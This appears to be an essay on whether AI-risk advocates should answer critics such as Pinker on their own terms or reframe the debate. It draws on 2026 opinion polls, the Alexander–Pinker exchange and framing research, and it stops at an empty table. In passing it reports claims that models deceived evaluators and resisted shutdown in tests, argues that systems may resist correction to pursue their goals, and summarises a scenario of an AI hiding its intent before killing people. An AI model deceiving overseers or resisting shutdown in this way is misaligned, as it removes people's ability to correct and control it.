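# Whether to Debate Critics of AI Risk on Their Own Terms or Reframe the Argument

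## The dispute over AI risk, its critics and their audiences

The dispute over AI risk is about whether advanced artificial intelligence could cause a catastrophe for humanity. Advocates, who argue that the risk is serious, include academic researchers, campaigners and some heads of the companies building the technology. Critics, or sceptics, reject the claim, or think it exaggerated or the wrong thing to discuss. For decades the argument was among a small number of philosophers and computer scientists, but by September 2026 it had entered American electoral politics. The conservative outlet The Blaze reported in *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026) that Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk all wanted to pace development. It also reported that Bernie Sanders had proposed a ban on artificial superintelligence (AI that far exceeds human ability), and that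 President Trump had rejected the idea because he wanted America to lead the race.

An advocate can respond to a critic's doubt as the critic put it and give reasons against it, or raise a different question to which the doubt is less relevant. Which is better depends a good deal on what the critic has claimed and who else is listening.

### The claim in two forms

In the loss-of-control form, the danger comes from the AI system itself. Developers train a modern system rather than writing its goals line by line, and training may leave it pursuing something they did not intend. A system can reach almost any goal more easily if it keeps running and has money, computing power and access to other machines, so resisting correction can serve its goal even if nobody designed it to seek power. If the system is also more capable than the people overseeing it, it may resist successfully, and then nobody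 can undo the mistake. In the worst case, humanity dies out or permanently loses control of its future. The field calls this possibility existential risk.

In the misuse form, people have the intent and the AI supplies the skill they lack. A small group uses a model to design a pathogen or break into a power grid, or a government uses one to make its hold on power unbreakable.

The *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026), from the advocacy group AIPI, summarises the proponents' case. It says that the most capable models already pursue goals their operators did not set, and that in controlled tests they have deceived evaluators and resisted shutdown. It adds that the abilities that speed up drug discovery also make cyberattacks and biological weapons easier, and that failures people can manage today would be intolerable in a system that ran critical infrastructure, defence or its own further development.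 Controlled tests can establish that a behaviour occurs, but concluding that it would lead to catastrophe requires further inferences, and most of the dispute is about those.

Neither form requires that catastrophe be likely. A campaigner quoted in Common Dreams in September 2026 listed a bioweapon on the loose, authoritarians entrenching themselves and a rogue AI hacker taking down the economy, and argued that even a 5% chance was too much. A critic who shows only that disaster is improbable has not answered this argument, but the advocate still has to give some reason for saying 5% rather than one in a million.

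### What critics dispute

Critics' claims differ in what a reply would have to address, and a good answer to one can be useless against another.

*AI will not become that capable.* Jobst Landgrebe and the philosopher Barry Smith argued this in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022). They hold that human intelligence comes from a complex system whose behaviour no one can capture in mathematics that a computer could run, so machines may excel at many narrow tasks without ever acquiring the general intelligence needed to outmanoeuvre humanity. A reply has to address what systems can do now, how fast they are improving, and whether the supposed limit exists. Events test this claim more directly than any other the critics make, because each new generation of systems provides evidence about it. If it were true, it would defeat the loss-of-control form of the argument. It would weaken the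 misuse form less, because a model does not have to outthink humanity to help someone culture a virus.

Yann LeCun, one of the pioneers of modern machine learning, and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued in *Scientific American* in 2019 that capable AI will have no drive to dominate. The psychologist Steven Pinker has long argued much the same. In their view, humans seek dominance because natural selection shaped them to. Intelligence is separate from the wish to rule, and a machine that never went through that selection has no reason to acquire the wish. More evidence of AI's capability does not answer this argument. An advocate must show that an AI could resist correction because of ordinary goals, without any instinct to dominate. The argument also doesn't address the risk of misuse, since a terrorist using AI would have his own motives.

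The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that people will have time to intervene. In their view, a powerful method changes the world only as fast as firms, hospitals and armies adopt it, and adoption took decades for earlier technologies of the same reach. Over those decades, people notice failures while they are still small and correct them. A reply has to address speed and detection, including whether failures would be visible, whether a dangerous system needs anybody to adopt it, and whether competing companies would stop if they saw a warning sign.

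Some critics argue that talk of extinction distracts from present harms. Timnit Gebru, who once co-led Google's team on the ethics of AI, is among the best known. They argue that public attention is limited, that systems already in use exploit workers and concentrate power, and that speculation about the far future draws scrutiny away from the firms responsible. All of this could be true even if extinction were possible, so proving the risk doesn't answer the objection. The advocate has to address priorities, and in particular whether concern about extinction really comes at the expense of concern about present harms.

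Some critics say the warnings are marketing, or a bid for favourable regulation. Andrew Ng, a co-founder of the Google Brain research team, said in 2023 that large technology companies were stoking fear of extinction because they would rather not compete with freely available models. The strongest form of the argument is that warning about a product's terrible power also advertises it, and that the rules written in response keep smaller rivals out. Trump went further and alleged a conspiracy behind the talk of AI slipping out of control, according to *ABD'liler yapay zekanın günün birinde insanlığı yok edebileceğini düşünüyor* in the Turkish newspaper Cumhuriyet. An advocate can answer by pointing to people who give the same warning but have nothing to sell, or by arguing that whether the warning is correct doesn't depend on who gives it.

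The same speeches often include another objection, that AI puts expert help within everyone's reach and early rules would forfeit such gains and cede ground to China. AIPI records this as the main opposing argument, and Trump himself has made the part about China. But this is an objection to early rules, and a person can hold it while believing the danger is real.

### Two ways to reply and four reasons for replying

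A frame is a way of presenting an issue that determines which question people ask and which considerations seem relevant. Reframing means replacing the frame a critic or listener starts with, instead of answering within it.

An advocate who answers LeCun's claim about drives on its own terms argues about where drives come from, whether training can produce something that works like one, and what the shutdown tests have found. An advocate who reframes might ask whether a company should release a system that it cannot reliably correct, or how much damage a malicious person could do with it. If LeCun turns out to be right, the first advocate has lost a premise, but the second advocate's questions still need answers. This makes reframing attractive, but it is also why reframing can look like an evasion.

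Critics also change the question. Gebru asks what deserves attention and Ng asks who profits, but neither argument addresses whether advanced AI is dangerous. An advocate who answers either of them point by point has therefore left the original subject.

What the advocate hopes to achieve matters as much as what the critic said, and at least four aims are in play.

Persuading the critic is the narrowest of these aims. The advocate has to find out which premise the critic doubts, because even a good argument about AI capability gives a critic little reason to change their mind if their objection is about timing.

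Persuading onlookers is a different task from persuading the critic, because the onlookers may never have shared the critic's doubt. An advocate who spends twenty minutes on whether machines want power could be answering an objection that no one in the audience holds, and might do better to address a different question.

Informing onlookers can conflict with persuading them. Suppose the evidence, fairly weighed, supports a 10% chance of catastrophe, and a debate moves a listener's estimate from 5% to 60%. The debate persuaded the listener but left them less accurately informed, because their estimate went from five percentage points too low to fifty too high. A debater who wants to inform onlookers has to give the critic's best points their proper weight, including those that weaken the debater's own case.

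Finding out who is right is the most demanding goal for an advocate, who must be open to losing the argument. The two sides need a claim that one asserts and the other denies, and some agreement about what would settle it. Reframing the question usually delays this, unless the original question was confused, for instance because the two sides meant different things by "intelligence".

### American opinion in autumn 2026

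By the autumn of 2026, the public in at least the United States had heard of the danger from AI and believed in it, but much of the advice that advocates give one another assumes otherwise.

*The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Quinnipiac University Poll released on 30 September, found that 73% of Americans were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, with 38% very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned. A quarter were not so concerned or not concerned at all. Quinnipiac surveyed 1,202 adults from 24 to 27 September, according to EconoTimes's *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026). 52% were more worried about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33% about autonomous AI agents doing the harm. So the more common fear is misuse, which the argument about drives does not address.

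Politico and the London polling firm Public First asked 2,064 adults online, between 13 and 15 September, how great the risk was that advanced AI would eventually destroy humanity. The Express Tribune reported in *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) that 17% thought this almost certain, 20% called the risk significant and 26% called it moderate, with a margin of error of 2.2 points. Views differed less by party than they do on most subjects. Seventy per cent of people who voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 saw at least a moderate risk, as did 60% of those who voted for Trump. The Blaze's further breakdown shows that the gap was almost wholly in the "significant" category, which 26% of Harris voters and 17% of Trump voters chose. In both groups, 17% thought destruction almost certain.

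These numbers are large, but a person can be "somewhat concerned" that something "could potentially" happen while thinking it very unlikely. Both polls also came soon after a burst of news about rogue AI agents and warnings from company insiders, which may have raised the numbers. But the headlines are unlikely to have created all of the unease, since Quinnipiac found that 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed from its March poll.

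The results also depended on the options offered. In the Politico poll, 48% said AI was good enough and that developers should pause to reduce the risks, while 31% wanted development to continue for its benefits. Quinnipiac offered four choices. Slowing down was chosen by 47%, while 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until their safety could be evaluated. CBS News, in *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), likewise said its September poll showed a wish to slow development, not stop it. An advocate could honestly quote any of these figures and give a rather different impression each time.

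About half of the Politico respondents thought that AI leaders who warn of human extinction believe what they say, while 26% thought the warnings were marketing. Yet 74% of Quinnipiac respondents said they had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Evidently many people think the warnings are sincere but distrust the people who give them.

### Belief and salience

Salience is how important people rank an issue relative to others, as distinct from what they believe about it. The Argument measured both for AI in a survey of 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June, reported in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026). In the survey, 27% said extinction from AI was likely, and 6% named AI as one of their top two issues. More than nine in ten of those who thought extinction likely, or 25% of all voters surveyed, did not name AI. Only about 2% of voters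 therefore both expected extinction and named AI, so most of the 6% must have had other reasons for naming it, perhaps jobs.

The autumn surveys had similar results. *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) describes a poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, in which 64% thought AI was developing too fast and about eight in ten considered it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. EconoTimes reported that when the same pollsters asked between 8 and 12 October what mattered most to people's votes, 85% named the economy, 84% the cost of living, 69% health care, 64% the war with Iran and 35% AI. *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) reports that the economy, health care and the war topped Gallup's list.

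The fewer issues a poll question lets people choose, the smaller the share who choose AI. In Pew Research Center's *Cost Concerns Dominate as Public's Economic Ratings Turn More Negative* (2026), respondents could say they were very concerned about any number of economic issues. Half said so about AI's role in the economy, compared with 73% about the price of food and consumer goods. AI got 35% where people could name several voting issues and 6% where they had two picks. The samples and dates differ, so these figures don't establish a trend, but they suggest how a campaigner and a sceptical strategist can each cite a poll that supports them.

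Lakshya Jain, who directs political data at The Argument, and his colleague Kobe Yank-Jacobs think the gap exists because the danger stays theoretical for people who see no effect on their own lives. They point out that voters oppose banning automation in most industries but make exceptions for software engineering and manufacturing, where AI has already arrived. Data centres fit the same account. People can easily picture one nearby, and Quinnipiac found 72% against having one built in their own community.

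Helplessness may also be part of it. Ron Theusch, a 58-year-old truck driver in Minnesota whom the Los Angeles Times quoted, brought up the film *Terminator* unprompted, but his chief worry was that self-driving trucks would take his job, and he said he had no way of controlling where AI would go. Voting did not offer him much control either, since few Americans thought either party was better at handling AI. Some people may also hold the belief only weakly, having answered an interviewer's question about something they had not considered before and did not think about again.

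Salience can change quickly. Blue Rose Research (2026) ranked AI 29th of 39 issues early in the year but found that it had gained more in importance over the previous twelve months than any other. Yank-Jacobs worries that only a crisis will make AI a top issue.

This changes what an advocate can achieve by debating a critic in front of a general audience. Even a flawless rebuttal of the claim that AI is harmless addresses a doubt that perhaps a quarter of the listeners have. Many of the others already accept that the danger is real but are preoccupied with everyday concerns, such as the price of petrol.

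## What it means to answer critics on their own terms

On 20 September 2026 Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, challenged Steven Pinker to a public debate about AI risk. Pinker declined to go on stage, but he published his arguments and invited Alexander to answer them, which Alexander did. Whether Alexander met Pinker on Pinker's own terms depends on which terms are meant: the venue and format, the question, the vocabulary or the premises. A speaker can accept any one of these without committing to the others.

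### Four things to accept or refuse

Venue and format determine how long each side may speak and who judges the result, and they also affect which arguments a speaker can use. An advocate needs several steps to explain why a machine with a harmless goal might resist shutdown, while a critic needs only three words to say "just unplug it." An essay has room for those steps, but readers can't interrupt to ask what a word means. Someone who refuses one format may still accept another. Two months after turning down Alexander's debate, Pinker made his case on a podcast as the guest of Michael Shermer (2026), in *AI Doomsday Predictions Don’t Add Up*.

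Answering critics on their own terms requires addressing the question they are raising. In October 2026 Prospect's *We’re all going to die, but not from AI* discussed an estimate by Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, that AI had a greater than 10% chance of wiping out humanity within a decade. The article argues that the real counter-argument concerns the framing rather than the number, and objects that the press treats people in the AI industry as the authorities on AI while ignoring critical voices. An advocate who defended the estimate would be answering a question the critic had set aside. To answer on the critic's terms, the advocate would have to discuss who counts as an expert on AI, and why.

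Vocabulary matters because it can imply claims. Commenters on the post *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker debate AI scaling* objected to Pinker's talk of machines developing an "alpha-male lust for domination". They thought he had missed instrumental convergence, the idea that almost any goal gives a machine a reason to stay switched on. An advocate who agrees to debate whether machines will lust after power ends up defending a claim he never made.

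Critics have the same complaint about advocates. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), ask whether the chess program Stockfish "wants" to win, and let the reader's definition of the word settle it. The Hinternet's *Consciousness Still Matters* objects that the answer affects what one should predict, because only something with intentions can have malign ones. In chess, Stockfish will take an undefended queen if that helps it win, whether or not we say it "wants" to. The objection has more force outside chess, where advocates have to predict that a system will keep pursuing an aim in situations nobody trained it for. They need to state that prediction, but they can do so without the word "want", and people can then test it.

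Premises are the claims a speaker reasons from. They are the easiest of the four to accept provisionally, since anyone can say "suppose you're right about that" and see what follows.

The critic's question matters more than the venue, vocabulary or premises in distinguishing an answer from a reframing. If Alexander had agreed to a venue Pinker chose, used Pinker's words and granted all his premises, but then talked about who should control AI companies, he would still have changed the subject. An advocate who refuses the venue and disputes the premises can still answer the critic's question.

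### Arguing from premises one does not hold

John Locke described this way of arguing in *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding* (1689). He listed it among the arguments people use to win assent, or at least to silence an opponent. It consists of pressing a man with the consequences of his own principles or concessions, and it was already called *argumentum ad hominem*. The phrase has since come to mean an attack on the speaker, but in Locke's sense it is an argument aimed at a particular person because it starts from what that person believes.

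Suppose a critic holds P, and an advocate shows that P implies C. The critic must now accept C, give up P or find a fault in the step between them. But the advocate has not shown that C is true. Locke noted that someone who shows me I am wrong is not necessarily right. He thought real instruction comes only from proofs that rest on the foundations of knowledge or probability. So arguing from a critic's premises can expose an inconsistency in the critic's position, but an onlooker who never believed P learns nothing from it about C.

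In "The Idea of Public Reason Revisited" (1997), an essay on how citizens of different faiths and philosophies can justify laws to one another, John Rawls described "reasoning from conjecture". A speaker starts from what he believes or guesses to be someone else's basic doctrine, and tries to show that it allows a political conclusion the other person thought it ruled out. A secular citizen might argue from a devout neighbour's own scripture that compelled worship has no value and that the state should leave religion free. Rawls required the speaker to be sincere, to explain openly what he is doing, and to say that he does not himself assert the premises.

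An advocate who argues from a critic's premise without believing it should say so, because listeners treat an asserted premise as the speaker's testimony and may come to believe it for that reason. If he thinks AI will soon surpass people at everything but argues at length as though progress had stopped, without stating his own view, he misinforms everyone who trusts him. Disclosure also lets him argue from one premise with one critic and from the opposite premise with another without contradicting himself.

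Pinker holds that every intelligent system is good at some problems and bad at others. An advocate who rebuts this premise gives evidence that ability is more general than Pinker thinks. An advocate who concedes it accepts it as true, and can no longer describe machines as simply "smarter than us". An advocate who argues from it says that he doubts it but grants it for the sake of argument, then tries to show that a system with uneven abilities could still be dangerous.

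Both Locke's method and Rawls's depend on getting the other person's premises right, which is difficult. Pinker attributes to advocates a belief in "perfect omniscience", which Alexander's argument does not need. The commenters who were surprised by Pinker thought he might never have read about instrumental convergence, though one recalled the computer scientist Stuart Russell explaining it to him in a podcast debate. A practical check is to restate the premise and ask the person who holds it whether they recognise it.

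### Pinker and Aaronson in 2022

Pinker had argued about the nature of intelligence four years earlier with Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist. The argument grew out of emails that also involved Alexander, the AI researchers Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis, and the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter. Aaronson recounts in *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!* that they were discussing whether ever larger successors of GPT-3, OpenAI's language model at the time, would be able to do all the intellectual work that humans do. Pinker, Davis, Marcus and Hofstadter were more impressed by GPT-3's blunders than by its abilities, while Aaronson and Alexander were more impressed by its abilities.

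Pinker asked what mechanism would make a superintelligence work. According to the blog New Savanna (2022), Aaronson offered him what Pinker called "superpowers". In the second round, which Aaronson published as *More AI debate between me and Steven Pinker!*, Pinker compared superintelligence to Superman. He argued that anyone can list Superman's powers and would recognise him, but this doesn't mean that one physiology could produce all those powers together, or that people could reach them by scaling up steroids, which do make people faster and stronger. Nobody will ever meet Superman, Pinker said, although people will build machines that fly and machines that see X-rays, each with its own technology. He denied that this was a quibble over a word.

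Pinker defined intelligence in terms of mechanism, as "the ability to use information to attain a goal in an environment". New Savanna's *Just what is intelligence anyhow* (2022) points out that this makes intelligence a relation between a device and its surroundings. On that definition, asking how intelligent a system is without naming a goal and an environment is like asking how well a key works without naming a lock.

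In an interview with the podcast AXRP (2023), Aaronson said that mundane things have limited the human brain, such as the energy it needs and the width of the birth canal, and that he saw no reason why there could not be far more general problem-solvers than us. This gives a reason to doubt that ability stops at the human level, since a data centre is not bound by biological limits such as the width of the birth canal, but it does not supply the mechanism that Pinker asked for. Pinker was asking how such a problem-solver would work, while Aaronson was asking what would prevent one, and a person can have a good answer to either question without having one to the other.

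### The challenge, the refusal and the replies

In his September 2026 challenge, Alexander wrote that Pinker had called people like him paranoid and preposterous enough times, and should now defend his position in public against someone who would push back. He proposed a formal debate with an audience vote and money on the outcome.

Pinker answered in the magazine Quillette on 26 September with *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026). He wrote that such debates reduce a complex issue to two sides, reward "zingers and gotchas", bring out the psychology of dominance and depend on who is in the audience. He had taken part in only one, alongside Matt Ridley against Malcolm Gladwell and Alain de Botton, and did not find it edifying, although his side won. He liked the idea of betting, but thought bets should be about verifiable predictions, not about whom an audience finds persuasive.

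So Pinker refused the format but addressed the question in a letter, listing four arguments against expecting a catastrophe from superintelligence. According to IT之家's *哈佛大学心理学家：渲染“AI 末日”无助于应对风险，应审慎开展安全工程*, a Chinese report on the letter, he also admitted that he had underestimated how capable language models would become and had not foreseen how recklessly companies would release them. The risks he takes seriously are bioterrorism, cyberattacks and AI agents that nobody properly constrains. He thinks careful safety engineering, backed by independent oversight, accountability and human control, will help with those risks, but that doomsday scenarios will not.

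The two men also quarreled about conduct. Alexander had accused Pinker of saying, or boosting others who said, that people fear AI because they are male and that nobody should trust them because they live unconventionally. Pinker replied that he had never called Alexander names, that he stood by calling most of the doom scenarios "preposterous", and that attacking an idea is different from attacking a person.

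Alexander then replied on his blog. He agreed that in-person debates are bad for finding the truth, and said he had not proposed one for that purpose. He thought Pinker's public writing on AI was dishonourable and had wanted to read it back to him on stage, asking "Really? Really?" after each sentence. He addressed Pinker's four arguments in order before turning to Pinker's honour. Separating the two was useful because a writer can behave badly and still be right about superintelligence.

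Pinker published his long answer, *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026), on 23 November, again in Quillette. Its first heading is "Really? Really?", and it begins with a passage from *AI 2027*, a forecast that Alexander co-wrote and that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. In one of the forecast's endings, a superintelligent AI waits until people believe it is safe, brings them cures and prosperity, and in mid-2030 kills nearly everyone with biological weapons. Pinker also cites Alexander's own estimates of the chance that AI will extinguish humanity, which range from one in five to one in three. This was a fair way to begin, because Pinker was responding to claims Alexander had put his name to and not to an invented opponent. But ridiculing the ending does not refute the steps before it, since the scenario could be wrong about the biological weapons and right that people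 would have lost control by then.

Hollis Robbins's satire *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl* (2026) judges both essays in the voice of the novelist Ayn Rand. It gives Pinker points for calling intelligence a mechanism rather than an elixir, for describing Alexander's probabilities as "moods with decimal points", and for arguing that AI's dependence on people for chips and electricity is a kind of insurance. Robbins's Rand complains that the public sees a frightened man and a calm man and has little idea what they are arguing about.

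Unsure what to do next, Alexander asked his readers in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 462* whether silence would amount to conceding. He observed that if both men thought so, they would have to write 10,000-word essays at each other forever. A stage debate has its faults, but it ends at a set time. Alexander did not feel that they had made progress, though he allowed that this might be his bias.

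### Whether intelligence is a single quantity

Alexander first took up Pinker's 2022 argument. In Pinker's view, doom scenarios treat intelligence as an amount of power that one can extrapolate from animals to dull humans, clever humans, AI and finally an omniscient superintelligence. He thinks that any intelligent system is a mechanism that is good at solving some problems and not others, and that it can learn about the world only by observation and experiment. These claims are separable because whether intelligence is one quantity is a question about a concept and how it fits the facts, while the dependence on observation would limit any kind of reasoner.

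Alexander begins by arguing from the models' record that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense of the word, that GPT-9 will be more intelligent than GPT-6, and that the series will at some point surpass humans. In 2022 Marcus noticed that early models could not say how many trophies were on a table after someone put down two and added another. Alexander predicted that larger models would overcome such failures, and by Alexander's account Pinker guessed that they would not. GPT-4 did the sum easily. In 2023 Pinker pointed to models that could not work out that someone alive in the morning and the evening was alive in the afternoon, and he doubted that improvement would be exponential. Since then an internal OpenAI model slightly beyond GPT-6 has solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow.

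Alexander is deliberately replacing a conceptual question with an empirical one. He asks what is left of the argument that intelligence is too slippery a notion to work with once people accept the evidence of improvement. This doesn't answer Pinker's claim about the concept, because each GPT could be a mechanism that solves more problems than the last, as Pinker says, without there being one quantity that each has more of. But Pinker had also used his view of intelligence to predict what machines would fail to do, as he did with Superman and the steroids. If a theory of intelligence repeatedly leads someone to expect progress to stop when it doesn't, that counts against the theory, or at least against using it to make forecasts. Pinker concedes much of this by admitting that he underestimated the models.

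A record of improvement does not show where improvement will end. For example, the series ½, ¾, ⅞ and so on rises forever but never reaches 1. Alexander accepts that progress will level off eventually, but answers that nobody has given a compelling reason for it to do so just below the human level. This places the burden of proof on those who expect it to stop there. His answer is reasonable, and Aaronson's remark about birth canals supports it, but it leaves open how far above the human level progress would level off.

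Alexander accepts Pinker's question and answers it with evidence for a general factor. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists summarise this pattern with a number called *g*, the basis of IQ. Alexander reminds Pinker that he has defended *g* in humans in his own writing. This is Locke's move. If one number can usefully summarise people's abilities, Pinker cannot reject the idea of such a number as confused. Alexander then extends the argument to animals and AI. Researchers have found similar factors in rats, primates and birds, and across animal species. Among AI systems, he writes, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto found that a single factor explains about 80% of the variance in scores on any benchmark. If that holds for two benchmarks that have nothing else in common, their scores will correlate at about 0.8, so a model's result on a grammar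 test helps predict how well it will do at software engineering.

Pinker answered the human part of this in 2022. He accepted *g* as a meaningful statistical variable, but compared it to horsepower, which is also meaningful but does not explain how a car moves. The comparison is a good one, and it supports both sides. We can know that a car with 500 horsepower will probably beat one with 100 without understanding engines, and a ranking of that sort is most of what Alexander needs. But no amount of horsepower will make a car fly. Similarly, we cannot use a factor that summarises the tests people have given to AI systems to predict how the systems will do at something quite unlike those tests, and running a factory or deceiving a government may be quite unlike them.

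There are other reasons to be cautious about the general factor, *g*. A commenter on the post *Contra Alexander on the bitter lesson and IQ* holds that *g* exists in humans largely because almost all of us have the same mental architecture, and that AI systems have no such factor except the raw amount of computation behind them, which the commenter grants is a huge exception. Correlations will also look stronger when a sample covers a wider range of systems. In a sample that ran from mice to whales, weight, length and heart size would all rise together, but this would be little help in deciding which of two whales swam better. In *Pinker on Alignment and Intelligence as a "Magical Potion"*, Richard Hanania suggested to Pinker that arguments over *g* had primed people to imagine one linear scale running across species and on to machines. That might explain why the idea of a single scale appeals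 to people who have defended IQ research, but it isn't evidence that the idea is false.

The advocate can drop the single scale and describe a system's abilities as a list of scores, one for each kind of problem. If system A scores higher than system B on every item, A is more capable than B, and nobody has to add up the scores or define intelligence. Alexander makes a similar argument in response to the objection that AI is "spiky", meaning much better than people at some things and worse at others. He agrees that it is spiky now, but argues that if every ability keeps improving, even the weakest will eventually pass the human level. The commenter on *Contra Alexander on the bitter lesson and IQ* goes further and claims that the usual arguments about an intelligence explosion, in which AI speeds up its own improvement, are only slightly weaker if intelligence is a bundle of separate capacities.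 The commenter largely shares Pinker's premise, but an advocate who doubts it could make the same argument, provided he disclosed his doubt, as Rawls required. This is probably the best reply for an advocate who wants to change Pinker's mind, because Pinker can accept it without giving up anything he believes about minds, though he can still dispute that every score will keep rising.

In his last reply in this part of the essay, Alexander uses a 2017 parody by Ben Garfinkel and colleagues, which argues that machines can never be larger than humans. The parody claims that size is not a single quantity, since a snake is long but not tall and a bubble has a large surface but almost nothing in it, so it is naive to call a machine simply "bigger" than a person. Yet a cruise ship is bigger than a person. Alexander concludes that words like "bigger" are ambiguous in close cases and perfectly clear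 in extreme ones.

The parody answers Pinker on his own terms by applying the form of his argument to another concept and getting an absurd result. It shows that even if a quality has many dimensions, something can still have far more of it than we do. But we readily call a cruise ship bigger than a person because it is longer, taller, wider and heavier. The two men disagree about whether future AI will exceed us in every dimension, as a cruise ship does, or only in some, as a snake does, and analysing the word "bigger" can't settle that.

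None of this answers Pinker's point about observation and experiment. Recent models' most impressive achievements are in fields where thinking is nearly enough. A proof about the Navier–Stokes equations needs no laboratory, but the AI in the *AI 2027* ending has to make biological weapons that spread quietly and work the first time, and even a brilliant reasoner may need experiments to learn how a pathogen behaves. Advocates can reply that a machine can read the many observations people have already published, and that people will give it laboratories if that seems useful. A system also doesn't need to know everything to do great harm, as Pinker's own worries about bioterrorism and cyberattacks imply. How many experiments a very capable system could avoid is an open question. Pinker and Alexander could make the kind of bet Pinker said he preferred on this question, though not on whether intelligence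 is one quantity. They could pick a problem that nobody can solve from existing data, such as finding a drug that works in patients, and predict how many experiments the next few generations of models will need compared with a good human team.

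## What it means to change the frame

Researchers use the word "framing" for two things. In equivalence framing, a speaker describes the same prospect in different words. In emphasis framing, a speaker stresses some aspects of an issue over others, so that listeners weigh different facts. Nearly every proposal to reframe AI risk depends on emphasis framing, but the most famous evidence that framing works concerns equivalence framing.

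### Six hundred lives, described twice

*The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1981) uses "decision frame" to mean a person's idea of the available acts, their possible outcomes and the probabilities that connect them. Tversky and Kahneman asked 152 students to imagine a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people, and to choose between two programmes. Program A would save 200 people. Program B had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Another 155 students read the same story with the outcomes described as deaths. Under Program C, 400 people would die. Under Program D, there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would.

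One third of 600 is 200, so on average Program B saves as many people as Program A saves for certain. Programs C and D are the same as A and B, because if 200 of the 600 people live, the other 400 die. Yet 72% of the students chose the certain option when the options were described in terms of lives saved, and only 22% did when they were described in terms of deaths. Tversky and Kahneman saw the same reversal among university faculty and physicians, so expert training evidently gives little protection against it.

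They explained it by suggesting that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and that each further life saved or lost counts a little less than the one before. A square root can illustrate such a scale. Saving 200 people for certain is worth √200, or about 14.1, while a one-third chance of saving 600 is worth a third of √600, or about 8.2, so the certain option looks better. Losing 400 people for certain counts as a loss of √400, or 20, while a two-thirds chance of losing 600 counts as a loss of about 16.3, so the gamble looks better. The wording has changed only the reference point, from everyone dying to everyone living.

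A forecast about AI can also be worded in two ways. "A 10% chance that AI kills everyone" and "a 90% chance that humanity survives AI" are the same estimate. A pause in development could be described as a certain loss of the cures that AI would have brought sooner, or as a way of keeping the world we have. If people gamble to avoid a sure loss, describing a pause as lost cures should make them more willing to continue development. But we can't infer the size of that effect, or even its direction, from the disease problem. In Tversky and Kahneman's theory, people also give small probabilities too much weight, so a small chance of extinction might still make them cautious.

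### Stressing one consideration over another

*Framing*, by the communication scholar Robert Entman (1993), describes how journalists and politicians select some aspects of a perceived reality and make them more noticeable, meaningful or memorable. In doing so, they promote a definition of the problem, an account of its cause, a moral judgement and a remedy. Entman's example was American news coverage of foreign affairs during the cold war, which presented a civil war abroad as the problem and communist rebels as its cause, condemned them as atheistic aggressors, and offered American support for the other side as the remedy.

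People who warn of losing control of AI usually supply all four parts too: the problem is a system nobody can correct, the cause is companies racing one another, the judgement is that this is reckless, and the remedy is a pause. In Gebru's account, the problem is exploited workers and concentrated power, the cause is the firms, the judgement is that this is unjust, and the remedy is scrutiny of those firms. Both accounts could be accurate, but people who hear only one will have a different idea of what needs doing from people who hear only the other.

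Entman also cites survey research on AIDS. A majority supported the rights of people with the disease when the question stressed civil liberties, and a majority supported mandatory testing when it stressed public health. Privacy and infection are different considerations, not two wordings of one prospect, and a sensible person might want to hear about both before answering.

In "Framing Theory" (2007), the political scientists Dennis Chong and James Druckman explain framing with a formula from an older model of attitudes. A person's attitude to something is the sum of *v* × *w* over all the considerations that come to mind, where *v* is how the person rates the thing on one consideration and *w* is the weight they give that consideration. The weights add up to 1. Suppose a voter rates AI at +3 for medicine and −2 for jobs, with weights of 0.6 and 0.4. Her attitude is 1.8 − 0.8, or +1. A speech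 about layoffs then shifts the weights to 0.2 and 0.8, and her attitude becomes 0.6 − 1.6, or −1. She has changed sides without learning anything new about AI. If the speech had instead given her evidence that AI destroys more jobs than she thought, it would have lowered her rating for jobs, which is ordinary persuasion. Real speeches usually change both the ratings and the weights.

"AI may take your job" and "AI may end humanity" differ more than the two AIDS questions do. They describe different events with different causes, and either could be true if the other were false. In the disease problem, both frames describe the same outcome, because saving 200 of 600 people means that 400 die. So an advocate who switches from one AI claim to the other can't cite the disease problem as evidence that he is making the same point in better words.

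Some researchers wouldn't call that switch framing. In the European Science-Media Hub's *Interview with Prof Dietram A. Scheufele on the challenges of science communication* (2026), Scheufele, who has studied framing for almost three decades, defines it as how communicators present information, as opposed to what information they present. By his definition, most advice about reframing AI risk is advice about what to talk about.

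### What happened when people read about AI's benefits or risks

*Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* (Bingaman et al., 2021) tested emphasis framing with a single sentence. Some Americans in a national online survey read that AI could make people safer and solve many of the world's problems. Others read that it brought many dangers and "could spell the end of humanity". Support for developing AI was 59% after the hopeful sentence, 55% after the frightening one, and 58% among people who read neither. Pictures of menacing film robots made no difference to support.

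A later experiment, published in *Science Communication* in 2025, used whole articles. In May 2024 the researchers surveyed 3,165 Americans from a panel that matched the census on age, sex, education, region and race. Everyone read a one-sentence definition of AI, and one group read nothing more. Another group also read a 426-word mock news article, "The Benefits of AI: Better Lives for Us All", which said AI would bring more accurate diagnoses, more efficient work, safer streets and personalised lessons. Another read 405 words on the same topics with the opposite slant, including the risk that students might never learn to write. Everyone then answered questions on seven-point scales. The table shows how far each article shifted readers' answers from those of the group that read only the definition.

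| Outcome | Benefits article | Risks article |
|---|---|---|
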